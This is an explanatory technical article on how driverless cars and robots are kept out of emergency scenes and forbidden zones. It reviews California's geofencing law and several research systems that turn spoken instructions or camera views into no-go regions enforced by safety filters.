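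A geofencing message might have kept more cars from entering the affected area, but it wouldn't have moved the ones that had already stalled. To get those moved, responders need to reach a person who can move them, and they have sometimes had to wait. At a private meeting, officials from San Francisco and Austin complained to the federal regulator NHTSA that it could take up to three minutes to get through to Waymo, according to a Jalopnik article that draws on a report by *Wired*. In one San Francisco incident, an operator waited 53 minutes on the company's hotline, compared with the 30 seconds the law now allows.

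Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, told the meeting that some things that had improved were getting worse again. According to AI Directory, the head of the city's fire department said that Waymos now often blocked fire station exits. An Austin police leader said the cars often failed to respond to officers' hand signals, despite what the company had told first responders. These accounts come from officials who deal with the problems. Without counts of how often the cars behave well, they can't show how common the failures are.

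The emergency law is also poorly suited to keeping cars from blocking a fire station, because the exit has to stay clear every day. The company could permanently mark the exit on its maps as a place where cars may drive but never stop.

On 8 July 2026, a week after the law took effect, NHTSA (2026) sent a letter to developers of driverless cars. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote that the agency had found "a clear pattern" of interference with first responders over the past several months. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Morrison denied that such scenes were rare "edge cases". He told companies to work on the problem immediately and said the agency would schedule meetings with them by the end of the month to hear their solutions.

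The letter doesn't mention geofencing. NHTSA wants the cars to recognise emergencies by themselves, while California gives officials a way to alert them. Both are necessary, since a car can't detect a fire around the corner, and officials may not have sent an alert by the time a car reaches an emergency. In December 2025, for example, a Waymo drove through a standoff in which Los Angeles police were holding a suspect at gunpoint, according to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*. Officers in that position are unlikely to be able to stop and report an address.

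It is too early to tell how well California's law works. There appear to be no public figures on how many messages officials have sent or how the fleets responded. The DMV's new reporting rules may not provide them, because the department's summary lists system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking, collisions and miles driven, but not geofencing messages. Useful records would show when the company received each message, when it directed its fleet, how many cars were in the area then, when the last one left and whether any entered later. The first two times alone would let a regulator check whether the company obeyed the law, but not whether the area was clear of its cars.

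### Stopping inside the perimeter

On 15 June 2026, police in Chandler, Arizona, were investigating a possible weapons incident when Dot, a robot owned by the food delivery company DoorDash, drove into the scene. Geo News (2026) reports that it did not respond to officers' warnings to turn back. Nobody was there to operate it, so the police contacted DoorDash, which sent a technician to remove it, and it left in a truck. A company spokesperson said that Dot had "stopped and waited safely while authorities managed the scene".

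Stopping makes a collision less likely, and engineers often design robots to stop when they can't handle a situation. California's regulations have a similar concept, the "minimal risk condition", defined as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. DoorDash judged the robot by whether it had hit anything, which is the wrong test for a forbidden region. The police had set up the perimeter to keep everyone out, so a robot that stops inside it is still in the way. It may block an officer's view or escape route, and somebody has to go in and fetch it.

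Section 38751, which doesn't apply in Arizona, directs cars to leave and requires a remote operator who can move a car on an official's instructions. Leaving can still be difficult. If the software marks the whole area as blocked, a car already inside starts its route in a forbidden place, and many planners will then find no route. The car freezes, which is what the responders were complaining about. The software therefore needs a separate rule for cars already inside, such as allowing them to take the shortest safe way out while refusing any route that leads back in. Near an armed suspect or a fire hose across the road, the safest choice may be to wait until an official gives permission to move.

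### Orders that outlast the signal

A car that obeys an officer at first can still move too early. Suppose an officer holds up a hand and the car stops, then a truck passes between them and blocks the cameras' view of the officer. If the software looks for orders only in the current camera image, it no longer detects the order to stop, and the car drives off.

In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*, Hogan raises the same question about Waymo's November 2026 recall over officers' hand signals. Waymo had already issued a recall for a similar defect involving school buses. It reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus sometimes moved again while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo had updated the software in all the affected cars by the time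 it filed the report.

Losing sight of an officer is weak evidence that the order has ended. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the officer has released the traffic in the last few seconds. Passing vehicles hide the officer 30% of the time while the order stands, and the officer is out of view 60% of the time after it ends. These numbers are invented, but they show how the probability changes when the officer disappears:

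0.05 × 0.6 / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.3) = 0.095

The chance that the order has ended rises only from 5% to 9.5%. The car should therefore treat the order as still in force until it receives a definite release, such as a wave from the officer. The restart interlock on a factory robot similarly requires a deliberate reset.

However, a car that waits for an officer to release it can wait indefinitely if the officer leaves without doing so, blocking the road and giving responders another stopped robotaxi to deal with. If the car hasn't seen the officer for a set time, it should contact a remote operator instead of treating the road as open. The operator can check the scene through the car's cameras or call the police.

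A geofencing message avoids part of this problem because it comes with a duration. The order stays in force when smoke hides the fire engines, and it applies to cars that have never been near the scene. But the duration is only a forecast. If the fire department closes the street for an hour and the fire burns for two, the order expires with hoses still across the road, and the officials who should extend it are busy fighting the fire. The company could call the sender ten minutes before the order expires and keep its cars off the street until someone answers. The law neither requires nor prevents this.

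## Robots told in words where not to go

When a householder tells a robot to "stay out of the kitchen while the dog is there", the robot's software has to fill in details that the instruction leaves out. It needs an outline of the kitchen, which in an open-plan home may have no wall on one side, and a distance to keep from that outline. It also needs a way to detect whether the dog is there and a rule for when the ban ends. If the dog lies down behind the counter, out of the camera's view, the ban should probably continue. If the dog walks in while the robot is already in the kitchen, the robot is breaking the instruction, which doesn't specify whether it should leave or stop where it is.

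In the warehouse system of Chae and colleagues, a language model, the type of program behind chatbots, fills in a form. The form has fields for closed zones, for a duration or a start and end time, and for events that change a rule. Each zone's name refers to an area already stored on the map, so the model doesn't have to invent coordinates.

The form also limits what an operator can ask for. A ban can depend on a fire alarm or a low battery, and the robot can be told to keep a set distance from people and forklifts, but not from dogs, because the form has no entry for them. A ban lasts for one mission unless it is permanent or has a time limit. If the operator closes Zone A for one delivery, it is open again for the next unless the operator repeats the ban.

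### An instruction turned into code

Seffo, Djuhera and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Do That!*, present a more flexible system called STPR (pronounced "stopper"), in which the language model writes a small program for each instruction. It works in four steps:

1. A prompt gives the model a description of the building, the instruction with any measurements, and the first line of a function in the programming language Python.
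2. The model completes the function, which takes the coordinates of a point and returns "True" if the point is forbidden.
3. The software scatters random points over the area, keeps those that the function marks as forbidden, and adds them to the map as imaginary obstacles.
4. An ordinary path planner looks for a route and rejects every position that is closer to one of these points than the robot's radius.

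The imaginary obstacle is a cloud of points, so it can have gaps. Suppose a flat forbidden region covers 20 m² and the robot has a radius of 0.2 m. With 100 points, a robot well inside the region has on average 0.63 points within its radius, and the chance of having none is e^(−0.63), or 53%. With 1,000 points, the chance falls to 0.2%. In Seffo and colleagues' tests, 100 points led to invalid paths in two of four scenarios, while 1,000 were enough in all four.

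The tests used a simulated house and a robot that had no sensors for the hazards. In one scenario, a hidden hole lay on the shortest route. The language model wrote a function that tests whether a point is inside the hole or a safety radius around it, and the planner found a 9.95 m route past the hole. This took 12.5 seconds, nearly all of it spent waiting for the model.

In the kitchen scenario, the prompt told the robot to avoid the kitchen when an animal was present, and a raccoon was inside. The model blocked the area around the entrance, which has the same effect as closing the door. This works well for a robot outside but would trap one already in the kitchen. The function also has no input for the time or the animal's location. The model determined from the prompt that an animal was present, so the entrance would stay blocked after the raccoon left, until someone ran the system again.

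The other two scenarios involved a security camera's field of view and the heat around a fireplace. Seffo and colleagues compared STPR with the same planners run without constraints and with two OpenAI models that had to draw the route themselves on an annotated overhead view. Each method had ten attempts per scenario.

| Scenario | Correct answer | Planner without constraints | STPR | GPT-4o alone | o3-mini-high alone |
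|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security camera | No path exists | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Hidden hole | A detour | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Animal in the kitchen | No path exists | 0% | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| Hot fireplace | A detour | 0% | 100% | 0% | 10% |

The planners without constraints were certain to fail, because the researchers chose start and end points whose normal route broke the rule. The two OpenAI models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models could do alone. Even when the two models avoided the hole, their routes were about 14 m long, 40% longer than STPR's best.

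STPR's perfect score covers only four instructions. Ten repetitions show that the model handles the same instruction consistently, but not how it would handle a new one. Seffo and colleagues found that each language model they tried worked either every time or never in a given scenario, and the smallest failed in all four. The prompts also supplied details that a householder would rarely know, such as the fireplace's coordinates, its heat intensity, a dissipation factor and a safe threshold.

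### When no path exists

A program that must always produce a route will produce a forbidden one when no permitted route exists. The OpenAI models failed this way in the camera scenario, and nearly always failed this way in the kitchen.

One of the planners in STPR, A*, searches outward from the start across a grid. If it runs out of positions to try before it reaches the goal, no route exists on that grid. The other planner, RRT*, connects random positions, so it can miss a route that exists, although this becomes rapidly less likely with more attempts. Missing a route is inconvenient, but it doesn't send the robot into a forbidden area.

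A robot can also plan a forbidden route because it has blocked the wrong thing. Seffo and colleagues adapted VoxPoser, an earlier system that identifies relevant objects in a camera image. The adapted system marked the raccoon as an obstacle and planned a path around it through the kitchen, although the instruction had put the whole room off limits.

Nav2 can give a costmap cell a finite penalty or close it completely. Seffo and colleagues argue that costmaps are inferior because a planner can always cross a heavily penalized area, which is true if every cell has a finite penalty.

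### Adding a zone while the robot is moving

STPR takes 12 to 18 seconds to produce a route, which is acceptable before the robot sets off. *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for handling instructions that an operator gives while the robot is driving, such as "Avoid the area surrounded by caution tape." A vision-language model finds the area in the camera image and draws a box around it. Software then uses the camera's depth measurements to project the box onto the floor and adds the result to the forbidden regions.

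A robot may get too close to a forbidden region to turn away. Santos and colleagues use reachability analysis to compute every state from which the robot can no longer avoid entering the region. In their system, a state consists of a position and a heading, because the danger near a boundary depends on which way the robot is facing.

The software divides the possible states into a grid and gives each one a value, which is at first its signed distance from the region. It then updates all the values repeatedly:

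value of a state = the smaller of its distance and the value of the next state

To work out the next state, the software assumes the robot's best command and the worst plausible disturbance, such as a slipping wheel. Once the values stop changing, each one measures how close the robot will come to the region under these assumptions. A negative value means the robot will enter it.

For a robot that can only brake, the state has to include its speed. The courier robot from the warehouse, driving at 1.5 m/s and braking at 1 m/s², needs 1.125 m to stop. If it is heading straight for a zone 1 m away, its value is −0.125 m, because even with full braking it will stop 12.5 cm inside the zone.

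A safety filter uses the values to take over from the planner and steer the robot away just before it reaches a state from which it cannot avoid entering the forbidden area.

When the operator adds a zone, the software has to recalculate the values. Most of the changes are near the new zone, so the software starts from the old values. In one simulation, recalculating took 3 seconds, during which a robot at the top speed of 1 m/s would travel 3 m.

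Santos and colleagues tested the system in two simulated rooms, one with a workout area and one with an expensive rug. With an ordinary map, the robot drove through both areas. When the planner received the forbidden zone described in speech but had no filter, the robot collided with an obstacle in the first room and drove over the rug in the second. The robot stayed out only when the system used both the zone and the filter. In the room with the rug, the filter was in control 62% of the time.

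The researchers also varied when they gave the instruction. When it came 9 seconds into the drive, the robot with the filter still avoided the workout area, but the one without the filter couldn't turn fast enough. At 12 seconds, neither robot could avoid the area, and the filter could only get the robot out as quickly as possible.

The wording affected the size of the zone. For "floormat and weights", the marked area was 0.83 times the true size, which left some of the true area unprotected. For "exercise station", it was 4.04 times the true size and took up most of the room. People who use a vague term to make the robot careful will often get a larger zone, but they may leave the robot no way through.

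The system kept a real wheeled robot out of an area marked with caution tape, and the robot reached its goal in 26 seconds. The ordinary planner took 18 seconds because it crossed the tape. These results are promising, but Santos and colleagues report only whether each method obeyed in each scene, not a success rate over many drives. Their update rule adds forbidden regions but never removes them, so the robot would keep avoiding the kitchen after the dog had left.

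### Zones from a work schedule

Building site managers often already have a written schedule of where and when people will work. *CORNAV* (Ali Pour, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) converts these schedules into forbidden regions. Each entry gives a room, a time window, notes on hazards and a label of "hard" or "soft". When someone sends the robot on an errand, the software selects the activities in progress and takes the outlines of their rooms from the architect's drawing.

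It aligns the drawing with the robot's own map by matching the walls. The typical error was 14 cm in an office and 28 to 39 cm on the three floors of a construction site, so a worker just outside the doorway might be standing on floor that the robot treats as open. Using the drawing was still a far more reliable way to identify rooms than using software that labelled them from camera images, which got only one of 30 areas right. With labels like those, a ban on entering the kitchen would usually apply to the wrong place.

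Hard zones become solid obstacles on the planning map. GPT-4o first checks the soft zones, in case the site manager has mislabelled any. It reads the hazard notes and gives each zone a score from 0 to 1 against four rules based on US construction safety regulations. The rules cover temporary structures such as scaffolding, unprotected edges, active work zones and unstable surfaces. A score of 0.7 or more turns the zone into a hard one. The model can't soften a hard zone, which is sensible because it means a mistake can't open an area that the manager has closed.

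Ali Pour and colleagues tested this step with eight invented entries. Four described real hazards but were labelled "soft". The model upgraded all four, left the four harmless entries unchanged, and made the same decisions in eight repetitions. However, a model that missed one hazard in three would still catch four out of four about 20% of the time. The test notes also described each hazard accurately, whereas a manager who picks the wrong label may well write poor notes too.

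The researchers then planned routes for 89 times in the schedules, using data a robot had recorded on site. The planner found a route in 74 cases, and none of these routes entered a hard zone. This result was almost guaranteed, because the planner treats hard zones as walls and the researchers checked the routes against the same outlines. In the other 15 cases, the planner reported that no route was possible. In six of these, the goal was in a hard zone. In the other nine, the robot started in a hard zone and would have been stuck inside a work area until the schedule changed or a person moved it.

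In a separate test with 54 requests, all routes from the complete system stayed out of hazardous zones. Compliance fell to 83.3% without the validation step and to 53.7% without the schedules. If a crew works late, a zone can expire too early, as can also happen with California's emergency messages.

### When a robot will cross a soft zone

CORNAV treats each metre driven inside a soft zone as five metres driven outside it. Suppose a robot can reach a storeroom by driving 10 m through a soft zone or by taking a longer way round. The 10 m through the zone count the same as a 50 m route outside it.

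| Route | Length | Cost per metre | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the soft zone | 10 m | 5 | 50 |
| Detour, open floor | 40 m | 1 | 40 |
| Longer detour, open floor | 60 m | 1 | 60 |
| Detour, narrow corridor | 30 m | 2 | 60 |

The robot takes the 40 m detour, but if the only alternative is 60 m long, it drives through the zone. The last row is less obvious. CORNAV also makes floor near walls more expensive:

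cost = 1 + 3 / distance to the nearest wall or hard zone, in cells

A cell three cells from a wall has a cost of 2. A 30 m detour along a narrow corridor can therefore have a higher total cost than a route through the zone, in which case the robot crosses the zone to avoid the walls.

The multiplier of 5 only determines how much longer a detour may be. It doesn't depend on how many people are working in the zone or how dangerous their work is. On one floor of the construction site, the robot avoided the soft zones in 79% of the cases where one was active. On the other two floors and in the office, it crossed them every time because there was no other route.

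*NORM-Nav* (2026) similarly uses penalties for spoken preferences about which side of an object a robot should pass on. A penalty suits that kind of preference, but a householder who says "stay out" probably expects the robot never to enter.

### How often software misreads an instruction

The planner enforces whatever restrictions the language model has written. If the model leaves the kitchen off the list of forbidden areas, the robot drives through it, even though every component after the model works correctly.

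Chae and colleagues measured how often this happens. They gave 150 English commands to four small language models that can run on a local computer, and to a program that looks for fixed keywords. The commands covered closed zones, time limits, costs and exceptions for emergencies. Automatic checks then accepted or rejected each result.

| Method | Correct | Accepted but wrong | Rejected | Wrong share of accepted |
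|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword program | 44 | 101 | 5 | 69.7% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 107 | 20 | 23 | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 122 | 10 | 18 | 7.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 141 | 7 | 2 | 4.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 142 | 3 | 5 | 2.1% |

The checks accepted 40 wrong results from the language models. Six of these omitted a closed zone or a rule about keeping away from people, while others left out a stop or added a destination. Qwen3.5-9B got every direct command right, but only 87% of commands that contained corrections or distracting details.

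The automatic checks rejected all 37 faults that the researchers planted, such as impossible values or conflicting rules. But they can't detect a missing rule, because a policy that leaves out the kitchen is still valid. For the same reason, if an operator closes a zone but also requires the robot to pass through it, and the model drops one of these demands, the checks can't detect the contradiction.

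These error rates may be optimistic, because the researchers wrote the commands themselves with the help of AI, and the model only had to choose from a short list of named zones and types of rule. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) surveyed 38 studies and found none in which a model misunderstood requirements less than 10% of the time on open-ended tasks.

Conditions in instructions seem especially difficult. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) warns that a formally valid plan can still miss the intended meaning if its trigger doesn't match the real situation. For example, "while the dog is there" can become "while the camera detects the dog".

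### Rules in household simulations

Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SENTINEL*, tested larger models on safety rules for household robots. The models first had to translate each rule into temporal logic, a notation for what must be true over time. The instruction about the dog would look like this:

always (dog in kitchen → robot not in kitchen)

Leaving out "always" would make the rule apply only at the first moment, and leaving out the part about the dog would keep the robot out of the kitchen permanently. Zhan and colleagues compared each translation with a correct version by checking whether any sequence of events could satisfy one and violate the other.

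In the updated results, 28.4% of GPT-5.5's translations and 23.4% of Claude Opus 4.7's differed in meaning from the original rule. Conditional bans, such as keeping paper away from the stove while it is on, were much harder to translate than unconditional ones. The test also counts translations that are too strict, so not every mismatch is dangerous.

The models then planned household tasks under such rules, and about 90% of the plans from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were safe. When the models had to carry out tasks step by step in a more detailed simulator, 67.3% of GPT-5.5's runs and 55.0% of Claude Opus 4.7's runs were safe. The two stages used different tasks, so their results are only roughly comparable.

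A robot can break a rule given to the model that plans its task if the program that plans its path doesn't have the rule. In one set of tasks, the robot had to carry a lit candle to another place without bringing it within 0.5 m of anything flammable. GPT-5, an earlier model, completed none of 100 attempts safely. It chose the destination, but a separate path planner with no information about the rule found the shortest route, which could pass close to flammable objects such as towels. STPR avoids this failure by giving the rule to the path planner.

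Most of SENTINEL's spatial rules concern distances between objects, so its results are only indirect evidence about rooms closed to robots. "Stay out of the kitchen" is easier to enforce than the candle rule because the kitchen doesn't move. But the translation errors matter just as much here, since the dog's presence is a condition, like the stove being on.

### Asking the operator

The obvious remedy is to show people how the software has interpreted their instructions before the robot acts on them. Chae and colleagues suggest displaying the instruction next to the resulting policy and asking the user to confirm critical changes, but they haven't tested this. Seffo and colleagues point out that an expert can read and correct the Python function. This is little help to most dog owners, who don't know Python.

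An outline of the forbidden area on a map would be easier to check. A user could see at a glance that the kitchen was left out or the wrong room was marked, but not that a condition or end time was wrong, so the software would have to state those in words. Clarifying questions also help, although *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that errors persist despite them when requirements are new or ambiguous.

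A second language model looks less promising as the checker. When Zhan and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 judge recorded runs, it missed or misidentified the danger in nearly 83% of the unsafe ones. Feedback from their formal checker, which identified the exact violation, improved safety about twice as much.

At Qwen3.5-9B's error rate, a warehouse that accepted 100 instructions a day would get about 98 correct policies and two wrong ones. An operator who had to check them all by hand might stop reading the confirmations, like a drone pilot who gets too many warnings. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) describes a translator that can decline to answer, and an earlier system that passes uncertain decisions to a stronger model or to the user. The operator would then have fewer, more useful questions to answer, but instructions that the model misread with high confidence still wouldn't be flagged.

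## Robots that infer forbidden regions from what they see

Operators can't mark every forbidden region in advance, because they can't foresee every hazard and some hazards depend on what the robot is carrying. The space above a laptop is harmless for an arm that holds a dry sponge, but it should become a forbidden region when the arm picks up a full cup of water. A user would have to draw that region before the arm picked up each cup and delete it afterwards. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) separates dangers that depend only on physical states, such as a collision, from those that a robot can recognize only if it also understands the situation. Holding the cup above the laptop is the second kind of danger, because nothing has gone wrong physically until the water spills.

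### A full cup above a laptop

Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, built a system that works out such regions for a robot arm:

1. A depth camera records 50 to 200 images of the scene. Software separates the objects, stores each one as a cloud of points and gives it a label, such as "laptop".
2. A language model, GPT-4o, receives the label of the held object, the label of one other object and a spatial relation, such as "above", "under" or "around". It answers whether that combination is unsafe. The software asks each question several times and takes the majority answer.
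3. Software turns every unsafe relation into a shape. For "above", it copies the laptop's points to a height beyond the arm's reach and fits a rounded box around both sets.
4. A safety filter changes any command that would move the gripper into one of these shapes.

In a simplified form, the rounded box comes from this formula:

value = (x / a)^p + (y / b)^p + (z / c)^p

Here x, y and z are the gripper's distances from the centre of the box, and a, b and c are half the box's width, depth and height. The shape is an ellipsoid when p = 2 and more like a box when p is a higher even number. The value is below 1 inside the shape and above 1 outside. If the laptop is 36 cm wide and p = 8, a gripper 16 cm to the side of the centre has a value of 0.39 and is above the laptop. At 20 cm the value is 2.32, and the gripper is no longer above it.

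The language model also determines whether the arm should approach an object more slowly and whether it may tilt what it holds. With the tilt limit on, the gripper's median rotation speed fell by 75%.

The system considers 12 spatial relations for each object, so a table with 17 objects takes 204 questions before any repeats. Asking for all the rules in one prompt would be faster but was much less accurate. On a test set of more than 50 rules, a single prompt produced 78% of the correct rules, and only 29% of the rules it produced were correct. Separate questions produced 99% of the correct rules, and 60% of the rules they produced were correct. At that rate, 50 real hazards would lead to about 33 unnecessary rules, each of which reduces the space the arm can move in. Brunke and colleagues adjusted the prompt until it was accurate enough on a validation set, so results with new objects may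 be worse.

People then steered the arm remotely with different objects in its gripper, five times for each combination of scene and object. For six of the eight combinations, the table gives the share of time in which the arm broke a limit.

| Scene and held object | No filter | Collision filter | Filter with inferred regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books, dry sponge | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Books, cup of water | 70% | 65% | 0% |
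| Laptop and books, cup of water | 59% | 42% | 0% |
| Laptop and books, lit candle | 65% | 51% | 0% |
| Balloons and paper towel, lit candle | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Balloons and paper towel, knife | 49% | 31% | 0% |

An ordinary collision filter is enough for the sponge but helps little with water or a flame. The zeros in the last column show that the filter enforces its limits well, but not that the limits were right. The researchers counted violations only of rules that the system itself had generated, so the table would still show 0% if the language model had missed a hazard.

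The filter didn't slow people down. In a separate test with a bottle, users completed 132 transports per hour with it and 120 without it. Without the filter, they broke a limit 5% of the time. The researchers also attached the filter to controllers that had learned five kitchen tasks from demonstrations. It kept the arm from putting a metal cup in a microwave or a spray can on a stove.

### How fast the robot may approach

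The filter uses a control barrier function, a number h that must not fall below zero. The simplest choice is the signed distance to the boundary. The filter requires that h shrink no faster than a constant α times h:

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

With α = 1 per second, the robot may approach at up to 2 m/s from 2 m away, but at only 0.5 m/s from 0.5 m away. Vector field inequalities, which some surgical robots use, impose the same kind of limit.

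This keeps the robot outside because the permitted speed falls to zero along with the distance. To prove it, multiply h by e^(αt). The product changes at this rate:

(rate of change of h + α × h) × e^(αt)

The rule keeps the part in brackets at zero or above, so the product can never fall. This gives a lower limit for h at any time t:

h(t) ≥ h(0) × e^(−αt)

A robot that starts 2 m from a forbidden area and always drives toward it as fast as the rule allows is 0.74 m away after one second, 0.27 m after two and 0.10 m after three, and it never reaches the area.

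The filter selects the permitted command closest to the one it received. Suppose the robot is 0.5 m from a straight boundary, and the planner's command is to move at 1.2 m/s towards it and 0.4 m/s along it. The filter reduces the speed towards the boundary to 0.5 m/s and leaves the speed along it unchanged. For a seven-joint arm and many forbidden regions, finding the closest permitted command is a small optimisation problem, which Brunke and colleagues' system solved 45 times a second.

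The calculation so far assumes that the robot can change its speed instantly. A real robot has to brake, and from a distance d it can stop in time only if its speed is at most √(2 × deceleration × d). For a robot that brakes at 1 m/s², the two limits compare as follows.

| Distance to the boundary | Speed allowed by the simple rule, α = 1 per second | Highest speed from which the robot can stop |
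|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.5 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 1 m | 1.0 m/s | 1.4 m/s |
| 2 m | 2.0 m/s | 2.0 m/s |
| 3 m | 3.0 m/s | 2.4 m/s |
| 4 m | 4.0 m/s | 2.8 m/s |

Beyond 2 m, the simple rule allows speeds too high for the robot to stop in time. At 3 m away, it allows 3 m/s, but the robot needs 4.5 m to stop from that speed and would end up 1.5 m inside the forbidden region. A smaller α fixes this but makes the robot approach more slowly.

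### When entry becomes unavoidable

Another solution is to build the brakes into h. Wu, Ghoreishi and colleagues (2026), in *Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams*, use this version, which dates from 2016:

h = √(2 × A × (d − D)) − approach speed

A is the available braking, d is the distance to the person or zone, and D is the distance the robot must keep. h is how much faster the robot could go and still stop in time. Wu and colleagues prove that some command always satisfies the limit for any single region, as long as h isn't negative and the robot brakes at least as well as the filter assumes. They also show how this guarantee can fail.

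**The filter overestimates how hard the robot can brake.** In one example, a robot must stay at least 1 m from a point. It is driving straight at the point at 0.8 m/s and is 0.21 m from the boundary. The filter assumes braking of 2 m/s², which puts the robot 0.12 m/s below the highest speed from which it could stop in time. But the robot can brake at only 1 m/s², so it needs 0.32 m to stop. Even with full braking and full sideways acceleration, it comes within 0.95 m of the point, so the filter has approved a state from which every possible command leads into the forbidden region.

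The researchers tested this with a simulated heavy drone and a person walking straight at it, from 91 starting states. When the filter used the braking figure of a lighter drone and allowed a late, hard stop, the heavy drone came too close in 48% of the encounters. It never came too close when the filter used the heavy drone's own braking figure.

**The region appears too late.** A filter can act only on regions that the software has already found. Suppose the heavy drone flies at 1.5 m/s towards a person who walks at 0.8 m/s. The person may also speed up by 0.5 m/s², which uses up half of the drone's braking. With a required distance of 1.05 m, including a small margin, the system has to detect the person from this far away:

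1.05 + 2.3² / (2 × 0.5) = 6.34 m

A forbidden region can also appear when a robot picks something up. In the simulated warehouse, a robot carrying a hazardous parcel has to stay 2 m from people, so picking one up beside a worker puts the robot in a forbidden region. Wu and colleagues' system therefore delays the pickup until the robot has enough room. Without this check, 217 pickups in one scenario began inside a forbidden region.

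**Two limits conflict.** If two robots approach a third from opposite sides, each pair considered alone can brake in time, but the robot in the middle can't back away from both. Wu and colleagues prove that in some of these states, every possible command leads to a violation, even though all the values of h are positive.

Conflicts were common. With correct braking figures, 20% to 70% of the 40-second simulations still contained a violation, depending on the scenario, and every violation in the analysed scenarios followed a conflict. Most violations were shallow, with a median deepest intrusion of 10% to 17% of the required distance. In more than half the cases, the robot wasn't moving towards the person or robot it came too close to. The simulated people ignored the robots completely, which real workers rarely do, so the rates are probably higher than in a real warehouse.

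### Rules written from the camera view

A mobile robot in an unfamiliar building has no finished map of labelled objects. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) presents CORE, a system that writes rules while the robot drives. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, looks for things in the camera view that matter to safety and combines each with one of four spatial operators.

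| Operator | Area it marks in the image | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ON | A surface meant for travel | A sidewalk |
| NEAR | An object the robot could hit | A desk |
| AROUND | An object and a band of pixels around it | A wet floor sign |
| BETWEEN | The area spanned by several objects | A row of traffic cones |

Other software finds the exact pixels for each rule, then subtracts the forbidden areas from the permitted ones. For AROUND, it widens the object's outline with a 50-pixel brush, which adds about 25 pixels on each side. With the real robot's camera, 25 pixels cover about 14 cm at 3 m and 32 cm at 7 m, so the width of the buffer depends partly on how far away the robot was when it took the picture.

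The software uses the depth measurements to place the pixels on a floor grid with 20 cm cells. It counts how often it has marked each cell safe or unsafe, and keeps the cell open if at least half of the marks are "safe". This evens out single errors but makes the map slow to change. If a cell has 200 safe marks before the model detects a wet floor sign, it takes more than 200 unsafe marks to close it. The distance to the nearest boundary on this grid is h, and the filter uses α = 0.25 per second, so the robot may approach at up to 1 m/s when it is 4 m away.

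The researchers tested CORE in a simulated warehouse, hospital and residential area. In the unsafe tasks, they placed the goal so that the robot's normal route led past a row of cones, too close to a forklift or person, into a wet area, over a curb or across grass. In the safe tasks, the normal route broke no rule, and the filter was supposed to let the robot through. They ran each method 30 times on each type of task.

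| Method | Success in safe tasks | Success in unsafe tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rules supplied in advance | 100% | 96.6% |
| CORE | 96.6% | 93.3% |
| Rules a language model wrote before the run | 93.3% | 16.6% |
| Obstacle avoidance only | 100% | 0% |

The rules written before the run, such as a rule to avoid hazard signs, were too general and helped only where the hazard was obvious. CORE came close to the result obtained with correct rules, which is impressive given that it had no prior information about the site. But the comparison doesn't show that CORE is better than a site manager who draws zones, because a manager who knows the building could supply something close to the correct rules in the top row.

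On a real Spot robot in a laboratory, CORE succeeded in 13 of 15 safe runs and 13 of 15 unsafe ones. Most of the failures came from misidentified objects or from rules the software put in the wrong place. In the simulations, the model sometimes recognised a hazard too late. In one hospital run, it listed a trash can and a table but not the wet floor sign.

Slow processing is a large part of the problem. The model takes about 4.4 seconds per image, and placing the rules on the map takes another 0.75 seconds on average. CORE ignores measurements closer than 3 m or further than 7 m, so it can only detect a hazard ahead within a 4 m stretch. A robot driving at 1 m/s covers more than 4 m before the first image can change the map, so if the model misses the sign in that image, it won't have another chance to detect it in time. At 0.25 m/s, the model would have about three chances to detect the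 sign.

### What CORE's theorem guarantees

The theorem limits the probability that the robot enters a forbidden region at any time during a run. The researchers set this limit at 10%, which is high for a safety guarantee. It rests on several assumptions:

- The engineers have a cautious estimate of how likely the system is to detect a hazard at each distance, and the estimate holds in all but a small share of situations. In the tests, this share took up a third of the permitted risk.
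- The robot starts with a clear area around it, 4 m in the tests, and collects enough images as it moves.
- An update of the map never turns the robot's current position into a forbidden one.
- The robot moves as its model predicts.

The detection estimate is the weakest of these. A sign that is hard to recognise in one image is usually hard to recognise in the next. A model that recognised a wet floor sign in 85% of images would miss it in three images in a row only 0.3% of the time if its errors were independent, but 15% of the time in the worst case. Ravichandran and colleagues allow for this by lowering their estimate and setting aside the worst situations. They used their judgement to decide how far to lower it, based on 100 images from their own test environments.

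The results fit the 10% limit but can't confirm it. Two failures in 30 unsafe simulated runs are compatible with a true failure rate from 1% to 22%. On the real robot, the rate was two in 15. The researchers also calibrated the estimate on the vision-language model's errors, but most failures on the real robot came from the later steps.

### Drawn zones are easier to inspect

A supervisor can check a drawn zone on the map against the floor and expect it to be in the same place tomorrow. An inferred region may exist only after the camera has faced the hazard, and it can change with the next image. CORE records its rules and a written reason for them, which would help after an accident. But if CORE misses a sign, the record has no entry for it, so a supervisor would have to compare the record with the image to notice.

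The boundary also depends on several steps, any of which can go wrong. If the software labels a laptop as a book, even a perfect answer from the language model won't protect the laptop. Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety*, criticise Brunke and colleagues' system because its language model receives only the labels, not the image. They also object that CORE infers the same regions whatever the robot is doing.

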